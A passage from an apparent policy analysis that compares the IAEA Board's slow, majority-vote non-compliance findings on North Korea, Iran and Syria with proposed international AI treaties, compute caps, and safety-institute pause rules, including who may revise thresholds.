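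The safeguards agreements also determine how much the Board must prove. Article 19 of North Korea's agreement, which follows a standard text, lets the Board report a state if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, so inspectors do not have to find a bomb. Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted a realistic standard because irrefutable proof was usually unobtainable. He does not think that ignorance alone justifies concluding that a state has diverted material. In his view, the Board should investigate any reasonable explanation, and the evidence should make diversion more likely than not.

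An AI treaty could use the same wording. Its council could then act on a finding that inspectors were unable to verify that a model lacked a dangerous ability. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level, came close to such a finding. However, under Article 19 the Board "may" report on this ground but is not required to, so a government can argue for waiting without breaking any rule.

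### Four findings

The Board took about nine months to reach its finding on North Korea. The safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, inspections began in May, and discrepancies appeared in July, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the recorded history of the reactor fuel it supposedly came from. In September, officials briefly visited a building under military control and saw only the part above ground. Later information indicated that it had an underground level.

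On 9 February 1993 the Director General requested access to that site and one other, and on 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance because it had refused access and the agency could not verify its declaration. The Independent reported that China and Libya voted against and that Pakistan, among others, abstained. On 11 May the UN Security Council (1993) passed a resolution on North Korea by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The crisis led North Korea to agree with the United States a year later to freeze its nuclear programme.

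The Board took more than two years to reach a formal finding on Iran, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). It usually acts by consensus, but on 24 September 2005 it voted 22 to one, with Venezuela against and 12 states abstaining, including Russia and China (IAEA, *Board of Governors Vote Tally*, 2005). *Iran feels the heat* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that observers attributed India's unexpected vote in favour to its new relationship with the United States. The Board postponed the report to the Security Council, as the British foreign secretary noted at the time (Iran Watch, *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, 2005). Carlson dates the case to 2006, presumably because he uses the date of the report.

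In April 2008 the United States briefed the IAEA about a suspected nuclear plant at Dair al Zour in Syria, which Israeli aircraft had destroyed in September 2007. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building "was very likely a nuclear reactor". On 9 June its Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent, according to Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. The count came from diplomats because the agency would not publish it, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. In its resolution, the Board criticised Syria for refusing to discuss the nature of the site since inspectors visited in June 2008 (IAEA, 2011). The Secretary-General sent the finding to the Security Council a week later (UN, 2011). China and Russia, which had voted against the finding, could veto any measure there.

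The Board took longest to reach its second finding against Iran. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), the investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites dated back to 2018. The IAEA (2025) listed five earlier Board resolutions, from June 2020 to November 2024, telling Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN News, 2025). DW reported that two members did not vote. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June.

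Despite the word "shall" in the Statute, the Board needed a separate resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The Board passed it on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. By then inspectors could no longer verify the status of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which they had estimated at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral does not itself impose sanctions and that Russia and China could veto further measures.

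| Case | First evidence | Finding | Time taken | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | July 1992 | 1 April 1993 | About 9 months | China and Libya against |
| Iran | 2003 | 24 September 2005 | More than 2 years | 22, 1, 12 |
| Syria | April 2008 | 9 June 2011 | 3 years 2 months | 17, 6, 11 |
| Iran | 2018 | 12 June 2025 | About 7 years | 19, 3, 11 |

The Board's voting rule made these findings possible. If governments had voted the same way under a consensus rule, all four would have failed, since one objection is enough to block a decision. Vetoes for the United States and China, as in the MIRI draft, would have stopped every finding except that of 2005, when China abstained. A rule requiring a majority of all 35 members, or 18 votes, would have stopped the finding on Syria, and one requiring two-thirds, or 24 votes, would also have stopped both findings on Iran.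 Some governments would have voted differently under those rules, since an abstention does not help block a finding when abstentions are not counted. Even so, adding a few votes to the required majority could prevent a board that is already slow from ever making a finding.

Delay would do more harm with AI than it has with reactors. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI's drafters cite, it would fall by a factor of 2.3 during an investigation as short as North Korea's and about 32 during one as long as Syria's. A developer under suspicion for those three years could then train the disputed model with about 3% of the original computation. The IAEA's rules also do not suspend a state's activities while the Board deliberates.

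### What the AI proposals take from the IAEA

Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and impose restrictions on deployment and security levels.

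In this plan, a project that crosses the threshold comes under supervision but does not have to stop. The proposal lists no power to halt training, though the list ends in "etc." OpenAI also suggested that governments or developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with the new organisation backing the limit. It does not say who would measure the growth and declare that developers had reached the year's limit.

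OpenAI also does not describe who would govern the authority, how it would reach decisions, or whether a developer could appeal. Altman and his co-authors wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They expected companies to adopt some of the requirements voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow. The proposal takes international inspection from the IAEA and adds powers over deployment that the IAEA does not have over reactors, but it has no equivalent of the IAEA's Board.

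PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants every UN member state to sign a treaty that sets up an agency "similar to the IAEA". Developers would need the agency's approval for all deployments and for all training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). General systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would be forbidden unless their safety "can be guaranteed".

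PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training (ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold), or is expected to have greater capabilities than GPT-4. Officials can calculate the first two figures before training begins. The third test is a capability trigger, and somebody must apply it by forecasting what a model will be able to do before it exists. PauseAI does not specify who would make the forecast, who would decide that safety had been guaranteed, or who would update the list of dangerous capabilities, which it expects to change. Its proposal includes no board, voting rule or appeal process.

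The agency PauseAI proposes would work more like a national nuclear regulator that licenses reactors than like the IAEA. A government may run a declared reactor unless other states act against it, but under PauseAI's proposal developers could not begin training until the agency approved. Disagreement on the agency's board would therefore delay training, and if the board were as divided as the IAEA's was over Syria, a developer might wait three years for permission. That would suit PauseAI, which accepts that some systems may never be safe to train, but opponents could also easily block a harmless run.

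| Power | IAEA | OpenAI's proposal | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | States, by treaty | Not stated | The treaty; nobody named to revise it |
| Gathering the evidence | Inspectors | The authority | The agency, with independent testers |
| Making the finding | Board, by majority | Not stated | The agency; no deciding body named |
| Ordering the halt | UN Security Council | Authority may restrict deployment | No run or release without approval |
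| Blocking the order | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Not stated | Not stated |
| Default | Work continues | Not stated | Work does not begin |

Academic designs have paid more attention to who would be judged. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four possible bodies. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. Countries could ban imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export specialised hardware to those countries.

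Trager and colleagues base their proposed organisation mainly on bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. It nevertheless resembles the IAEA more closely than OpenAI's or PauseAI's does, because it would judge whether states meet their obligations. If the standards contained a capability trigger, each country's own regulator would presumably apply it to the models developed there. The organisation might later conclude that a regulator was too lenient and withdraw the country's certificate, but it would not declare that a particular model had reached the trigger. This could work for dangers that build up over years of poor supervision, but it would be too slow for a single training run that became dangerous within weeks, unless the national regulator acted first.

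MIRI's earlier draft copies the IAEA's institutions more fully than any of these, with a conference of states, an elected council and a Director-General. It differs from the IAEA model in letting the agency's own staff pause a training run.

### Can inspectors count what matters?

The case for an IAEA-style agency rests partly on an analogy between nuclear material and the physical inputs to AI. Dangerous nuclear work needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, sample and seal, and advanced AI similarly needs many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy "could go a long way", and PauseAI also proposes inspections of data centres and chip factories, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers.

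Within two months of inspections in North Korea, the IAEA noticed that the declared plutonium was inconsistent with the declared fuel. The measurements showed that the declaration was unreliable, but not how much more plutonium North Korea had made. Inspectors told its government only that they could not exclude additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". The Board's case rested on this evidence and on North Korea's later refusal of access. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare records of chips and electricity with the training runs that a developer had declared.

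The analogy with the IAEA is weaker for a capability trigger. Nuclear inspectors do not have to work out whether plutonium is dangerous, because governments settled that when they wrote the treaties. AI inspectors would have to find out what a model can do as well as how much computation was used to train it, and a model's capability does not always match the computation used. PauseAI expects that developers may eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It also warns against relying fully on capability tests. If someone copied or stole a model, inspectors would find nothing missing, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

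Nuclear inspectors also have to judge purposes. Diversion means using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, and Carlson notes that the IAEA may infer it from indirect signs. The Board can therefore reach a finding without a complete count of the material. An AI council would have less to count, so it would depend on such inference much more often.

### Whose evidence the inspectors use

The Statute forbids the Director General and staff from taking instructions from any government, and member states promise not to influence them. However, the Board appoints the Director General, with the conference's approval, and has authority over him. Every government that faced a finding in these cases attacked the process. North Korea accused the secretariat of joining a plot to strangle the country's socialist system. Iran has called the Board's decisions political and says the agency's handling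 of the dispute has damaged confidence in its impartiality.

The agency's use of foreign intelligence raises a harder problem than these predictable complaints. North Korea objected that the agency had relied on information from a third party when it asked to visit the two sites. The United States was a key source in the Syrian case. According to Crail, diplomats from abstaining countries did not directly dispute the agency's technical conclusions, but they worried about its reliance on intelligence from other states. Inspectors need such information to find secret sites, but using it will make them appear to work for the country that supplied it. Rival powers racing to build AI would have even stronger reasons to plant or withhold evidence about each other's laboratories.

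The agency can partly overcome this by requesting a special inspection, which gives it access beyond its routine visits. By 2011 it had used this power only twice, once at Romania's own request and once in North Korea. Olli Heinonen, who led the Syrian investigation until 2010, told Crail that the agency should have used all its authority there. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, thought that a Syrian refusal would have given the referral "much more substance". An AI inspectorate could use the same tactic. If its staff requested a particular test on an unreleased model and the developer refused, the council could vote on the basis of that refusal without depending on any intelligence service.

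### Governments as judges

Governments on the Board have often voted for reasons other than the evidence. Russia argued in 2011 that the Syrian site no longer existed and therefore posed no threat, but this had no bearing on whether Syria had hidden a reactor. A Russian diplomatic source also called the resolution "untimely", as European governments were then pressing Syria over its crackdown on protesters. Findlay thinks controversy is inevitable in every case, because governments with different interests and allegiances make the final judgement.

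Some countries may have avoided a finding altogether. Findlay examines the agency's investigations of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2004–2005 as cases of possible non-compliance, but neither country is among Carlson's six. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls for clarity about what counts as non-compliance and how the agency should detect and handle it. In Crail's account of Syria, several abstaining governments had a more reasonable ground for caution, because they thought "very likely" fell short of what a referral required. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American official, replied that the agency had set an important precedent by drawing reasonable conclusions despite Syria's refusal to cooperate.

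Majority voting reduces the damage that biased governments can do. Opponents of the findings on Syria and Iran lost, and they kept losing as the Iranian dispute went on. The November 2025 resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The June 2026 resolution passed by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions (IAEA 2026). A hostile minority could not block the Board, though the search for wider support may have slowed it.

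An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have to judge the United States and China from the start, because the leading developers work there. The IAEA's Board has never had to find a permanent member of the Security Council in non-compliance with a full safeguards agreement, because the NPT requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept one. Its findings have been against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. If the AI agency's board followed the IAEA Statute, the United States and China would both have seats as the most technologically advanced members, and both could offer trade, arms or protection to governments with the other votes. A majority against either country would be harder to assemble than the one against Syria, and either would have more power to ignore the result.

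Even a correct and timely finding would still have to be enforced. Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Lawfare, 2024) focuses on this problem, comparing the IAEA's work on Iran with that of a similar inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges after finding it in violation, but Russia supported Syria and the Security Council did not adopt stricter measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but the OPCW opened no official investigation. Wasil adds that governments founded the IAEA after the atomic bombings had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will pose a comparable threat.

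Wasil still thinks that inspectors who can supply trusted information are essential in a crisis, and that an AI agreement need not last for ever. If a joint laboratory did the most dangerous research, the agreement would need to hold only until its scientists had learned to build advanced systems safely, which he suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The history of Iran partly supports him. The 2005 finding contributed to a real restriction, but only after more than ten years. Security Council sanctions led to negotiations and then to an agreement, in force from 2016, under which Iran reduced its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and American sanctions substantially weakened it.

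Findlay argues from nuclear cases that enforcement cannot be made automatic, because ambiguous cases will always arise that no definition anticipated, and that the agency needs room for diplomacy. This counts against answering Wasil with a rule that a finding leads directly to penalties without a Security Council vote. The trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose are more promising. Each country could impose them on its own, so a permanent member of the Security Council could not veto them, though few countries could afford to stop trading with both the United States and China.

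PauseAI's licensing rule would avoid some of the delay, since a developer that started a run without approval would already be in breach. But refusing a licence stops a developer only if the developer's government enforces the refusal. If that government sided with the developer, the other members would have the same choices they have had over Iran, namely sanctions, negotiation or force.

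## Compute-cap treaties: who may move the number

The IAEA's Board took between nine months and seven years to find that a country had broken its obligations. Several proposals for AI treaties try to avoid that step by banning every training run above a fixed amount of computation. Officials could then tell whether a planned run is lawful from the chips and hours it would use, without deciding what the model will be able to do. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so somebody has to be able to lower the limit.

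### The 2023 draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is a complete draft treaty of fourteen articles with two compute thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers must show that they follow safeguards such as information security and outside audits. Article II describes computation as a "proxy for the model's capabilities".

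The states themselves would enforce the cap. Each would report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a run "before or immediately after" it crosses the Moratorium Threshold. The parties would still have to negotiate a protocol for admitting independent evaluators to their countries. If one government accused another of allowing an oversized run, Article XII would require them to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. The draft gives no international body the power to determine that a run broke the cap.

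The draft still requires some capability findings despite the cap. Article II also requires states to prohibit human-level AI, ASI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, however little computation they used. Article I defines human-level AI as AI that performs as well as people at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would be under the cap but still illegal if it reached this level. The draft does not assign that decision to anyone, so presumably the developer's government would make it. Governments must report suspected cases to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto a response.

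### A conference that reviews and an agency that adjusts

A conference of the parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. Under Article X, it would also "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds. The draft does not give the conference the power to adopt a change, and it contains no majority, quorum or amendment procedure. The general law of treaties would presumably apply instead, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If eighty of a hundred parties agreed to lower the cap to 10^23 FLOP, the other twenty could lawfully go on training at 10^24.

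Article VI gives the task to a different body, an international agency that does not yet exist. The parties undertake to negotiate in good faith to create this agency, which would verify compliance, do research on powerful AI, and be "responsible for adjusting" both thresholds. Miotti and Wasil's draft does not state how the agency would represent governments, how it would vote, or whether the Geneva conference could overrule it. A similar obligation in the NPT, one of the treaties on which the draft is based, has required parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons.

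The draft sets a standard of evidence for ending the ban, but not for raising or lowering the Moratorium Threshold. The agency may remove the threshold if it acquires "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and ASI. "They" seems to mean the agency's own staff, who would then be judging their own competence.

A government that disliked a new cap could also leave the treaty. It would have to give six months' notice and name "extraordinary events" that had jeopardized its supreme interests, but it would decide for itself whether such events had occurred. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, so in its first years the conference might consist of a few countries with no frontier developers.

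### Other drafts, other hands

Miotti and Wasil drew on an earlier blueprint, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the treaty's two thresholds. Only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the parties lowered the first threshold, work would pass from companies to the laboratory. If they raised the second, the laboratory could develop models with more compute.

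An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposes compute thresholds with "a procedure to lower these over time". It mentions no procedure for raising them. It also proposes an international commission, but describes the commission's job as monitoring compliance.

The essay Keep the Future Human proposes that an international agency agree on compute limits "via discussion with the signatories", and that those limits then have legal force in each country. The agency could later lower a limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise one if this were "deemed safe and advisable". The essay suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard for raising a limit. No one can come close to proving a present-day model safe, so in practice the limits would only fall. Lowering them would also require judgement, because the agency would have to work out how much the algorithms had improved.

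The campaign group ControlAI published the most ambitious plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. Written by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, it would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, to give researchers time to learn how to build safe ones. ControlAI's later brief for individual governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would have a national body set the compute threshold. Developers would need a licence to train above 10^25 FLOP. An AI Safety Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would both define the thresholds, including the capabilities that matter for licensing, and have the power to order the shutdown of a model. The brief does not specify who would appoint the board, how it would vote or whether a developer could appeal. Boards in different countries could also choose different thresholds.

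The brief also prohibits some abilities regardless of the computation used, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from a designated environment, and improving other AI systems. The regulator could withdraw the licences of a developer that broke these rules and delete its systems, so the regulator's staff would still have to decide whether a system had a prohibited ability.

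Domestic laws have been clearer about who revises a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on runs above 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recounts that California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, these texts assigned revision to the EU AI Office, the American Secretary of Commerce and a California state agency. A single office can act within weeks because a government above it can correct it. Sovereign states have no government above them, so a treaty has to specify which of them must agree.

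### Why count computation at all

The case for a compute cap is that nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, but officials can calculate beforehand how much computation its training will use, and that amount is a fair guide to the capabilities.

MIRI's drafters and PauseAI both accept the claim about prediction. Waiting for test results does not remove the uncertainty either. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test can greatly change a model's score, and that the UK's institute does not regard its evaluations as a certificate of safety. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Governments could argue for a long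 time over such a result, but hardly over whether 3 × 10^24 exceeds a cap of 10^24.

The same uncertainty also undermines confidence in the cap, because if nobody can predict what a run will produce, nobody can be sure that runs below 10^24 FLOP are safe. Whoever chooses the number is making a rough forecast about every model below it. The 2023 draft lists "predictions of dangerous capabilities" among the requirements that regulators might place on developers between the two thresholds. A defender could reply that it is easier to forecast what a whole class of models will probably be unable to do than to forecast one model's abilities, and that drafters can leave a margin for error. That is a good reason to set a low cap, but it doesn't tell the parties how low to set it.

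The strongest part of the argument is that compute can be counted. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make them. Scholefield and colleagues quote Sastry and others, who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". *Keep the Future Human* also describes a training procedure that yields cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation a developer used. Other measures are harder to count or monitor. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI regulation, found model architecture hard to quantify and found no standard method for measuring the quality of training data. The number of parameters is easy to state, but both they and *A Narrow Path* prefer computation because officials can monitor it more easily.

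Somebody still has to decide which operations count toward the cap. The 2023 draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, meaning one on numbers stored in 32 binary digits. Developers do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Read literally, the cap would not count those operations. A table of conversion rates would fix this, but an 8-bit operation does not contribute a fixed fraction of what a 32-bit one does, so whoever writes the table would have to measure how well models train in each format.

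Researchers also disagree about which stages to count. Some would include only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while others would add later training and even the computation used to run the finished model. Counting only pre-training would leave out the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026, for example. The 2023 draft refers to the computation "required to develop" a system, which presumably includes reinforcement learning but not daily use.

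The claim that computation tracks capability rests on scaling laws, measured regularities in how models improve with more training computation. Sara Hooker, one of the critics whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, objects that these are observations about past models and not laws of nature. They are also poor guides to particular abilities, such as finding software flaws. More recently, developers have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which adds capability when the model runs without increasing the training total.

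Some proposals have responded by also limiting inference, the computation used to produce answers. Keep the Future Human calls for global limits on both training and inference. ControlAI would license data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre running constantly at just under that speed would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. These limits cover more of what makes a model capable, but they also add more numbers for somebody to revise.

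Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and the EU uses it this way. Mistakes matter less in a filter because a regulator then examines the selected models and can release the harmless ones. Under a moratorium, no examination follows. A harmless run at 2 × 10^24 FLOP stays forbidden, and a dangerous one at 9 × 10^23 goes ahead unless somebody notices in time. Evidence that compute works well as a filter therefore only weakly supports using it as a ban.

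### What a fixed cap permits after three years

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years can do what needed *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP at the start. At a threefold yearly gain, the estimate that MIRI's drafters cite, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap three years after the treaty took effect would match a run of 10^24 × 3^3, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, on the day it took effect. At a sixfold gain, it would match a run of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

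| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year, a 10^24 run matches an original run of | After three years | Cap needed after three years to keep the original limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

At the threefold rate, a company obeying the 2023 draft's cap would after three years be training models beyond the level that Bilge's treaty originally barred everyone, including the joint laboratory, from exceeding. MIRI's November 2025 draft sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, the same as Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft. Because training methods had improved since 2023, MIRI's draft in effect allows more capable models.

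These calculations are simplified, because gains differ from task to task and a method that helps at one scale may not help at another. A ban on large runs might also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from. MIRI's proposal would also prohibit much of that research. The 2023 draft defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article but does not restrict it in any later one, so it depends entirely on revising the cap. Over the 20 years of ControlAI's moratorium, a constant threefold annual gain would multiply efficiency about 3.5 billion times. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a 20-year plan can't rely on its initial cap.

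### Judging capability by the year

To lower the cap correctly, the parties need to know the yearly gain in training efficiency, which they cannot measure from the chips. Researchers estimate it by comparing the computation used by older and newer models that reach the same score on the same tests. The estimate depends on which tests they choose, whether the models had seen the questions in training, and whether the tests still separate strong models from weak ones. A Geneva conference divided between a twofold and a sixfold yearly gain would be arguing about what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do. After three years, the caps based on those two rates would differ by a factor of 27.

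Whoever is allowed to revise the cap makes a capability finding about all models of a given size instead of one model. This has advantages, since the deciders can use models that already exist, no company is waiting for permission to continue, and the result does not accuse any particular country. But a mistake applies to every developer at once, and the evidence may be out of date. Companies keep their best training methods secret, so an estimate based on published models will miss them. The government that hosts the most efficient developers would have the best information about how fast training methods are really improving. It would also gain most from leaving the cap alone, because its companies would get more capability than their rivals from the same permitted computation.

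Annual meetings are also slow for this purpose. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, a cap that was right in January allows six times too much by the following January. Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds every couple of months. With revisions every two months, the excess would stay below about 35% at the sixfold rate, or 20% at the threefold rate, if the deciders had estimated the rate correctly. A hundred governments are unlikely to meet and agree six times a year, so they would have to delegate to a standing body, as in MIRI's proposal, which lets technical staff update the limits subject to a veto.

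Drafters could instead write a schedule into the treaty, under which the cap falls to a third of its level every year unless the parties vote otherwise. In a deadlock the cap would keep falling, and governments that wanted a looser limit would have to find the votes. But if algorithmic efficiency actually rose sixfold a year, the cap would be eight times too loose after three years, and if it rose only twofold, the cap would be more than three times too strict. The treaty would therefore have to say who could correct the schedule and by what majority.

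The 2023 draft makes the cap harder to lower because it bans possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as developing them, with no exception for existing models. Lowering the cap from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in the third year would outlaw every model trained lawfully between those two levels, including those that businesses and public services relied on. Their owners would press their governments to vote against the change. Applying each new cap only to future training runs would remove most of that resistance, but Article III gives a reason not to exempt old models, recognising that better prompting can make a finished model dangerous without further training.

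## Safety institutes and expert panels as deciders

Anyone who lowers a compute cap has to judge how much training methods have improved, and few governments employ people who can do that. Some proposals therefore give scientists a formal part in the decision. A safety institute tests models itself, while an expert panel writes an assessment of what institutes, universities and companies have found. The difference matters most when a developer wants to keep something secret, because an institute with a legal right of access can insist on examining an unreleased model, whereas a panel has to wait until somebody else has examined it.

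### Institutes that test the models

In March 2025, after reviewing earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which had outlined the idea in *Time* the year before. Under this treaty, a developer may begin a training run above a compute threshold but must accept audits. Governments stop the run only if safety institutes find its risks unacceptable. The compute threshold therefore determines which models are examined, and the institutes' finding is the capability trigger.

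Under the Conditional Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide which computation counts towards it. They could also add other measures if compute proved a poor guide. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a number for the threshold. Among the proposals they review, Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP and the others range from 10^21 to 10^25, partly because crossing the threshold leads to safeguards in some and to a ban in others.

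The review also compared the institutions that earlier authors proposed. Most draft treaties would create a new international agency, and several would add a joint laboratory with the sole right to train the most powerful models. Researchers who think a treaty is out of reach for now would instead strengthen existing bodies and voluntary standards. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty, but they would build it on existing institutes and exempt nobody, so an international laboratory would face the same audits as a company.

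Those audits cover the model, the developer's information security, and its governance (its risk management procedures and safety culture). Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development that the institutes approve, with access to some or all of its internal workings, so evidence would keep arriving while a run could still be stopped. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits. Scholefield and colleagues attach no penalty to failing those two, so a developer with weak security but a harmless model might be free to continue.

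The two sentences of the rule for pausing lead to different outcomes when tests are inconclusive. Under the first, the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". Under the second, governments should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk". If the institutes are neither convinced that the model is safe nor able to determine that it is dangerous, the run should not continue under the first sentence, but the second would not require a pause. OpenAI was in this position with Astra for twenty-five days in August 2026, when it could not rule out the Critical level but had not yet found that the model met it.

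Scholefield and colleagues also don't define "unacceptable." The term covers loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use. The institutes may ask a developer for a safety case, a structured argument that risks stay below quantified levels, but Scholefield and colleagues don't say who would choose those levels. Presumably the institutes would, in which case they would set the trigger as well as apply it.

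### One institute or the whole network

Scholefield and colleagues are inconsistent about who orders the pause. In their abstract, an international network of institutes has "authority to pause development". In the treaty's provisions, the institutes reach a verdict and the member states "bear ultimate responsibility" for pausing the model. The institutes are probably meant to decide and governments to carry out the decision. However, the provisions do not prevent a government from refusing, and they give the developer no appeal.

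They also do not settle whether one institute can act alone. They refer to the institutes in the plural throughout and contain no voting rule, no procedure for a disputed result and no default. The review cites Ziosi and others, who point out that an institute may be able to run tests needing deep access and security clearance only on models from its own country, and who conclude that institutes would have to recognise each other's results. In that case, the American institute would in effect rule on American models and a Chinese one on Chinese models. Scholefield and colleagues consider both countries essential to the treaty, but they report that China had no official national institute at the time, only five institutions that together did similar work.

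The British and American institutes have jointly tested models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scholefield and colleagues cite this as a sign that public testing and shared results can work. The joint tests are weaker evidence that a network could rule on a model, because neither institute used the results to order a pause.

The choice of voting rule, which is left unspecified, would make a large difference. Suppose three institutes examine the same model, and each independently has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous.

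| Who can order a pause | Dangerous models paused | Safe models paused |
|---|---|---|
| The home country's institute alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Only all three together | 51.2% | 0.1% |

A two-thirds rule does better than the home institute alone on both counts. As with the two governments in the MIRI draft, the advantage shrinks if the judgements are correlated, and foreign institutes with less access would also miss more. Still, by these figures, requiring the whole network to agree, which diplomats might find most natural, would let about half of the dangerous models continue.

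### A commission that advises a council

A plan from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, would keep scientists further from the final decision. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention, a treaty in which governments agree on aims and procedures and leave detailed obligations to later agreements called protocols. The first priority would be a Protocol on AI Safety with four levels of risk.

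Governments would not need common rules for AI that poses negligible risk to the world. Where the risk is manageable, everyone who develops or uses the system would need a licence. Systems with a higher but still tolerable risk would be confined to an international joint laboratory. Nobody could develop a system with unacceptable risk until safety methods had reduced it.

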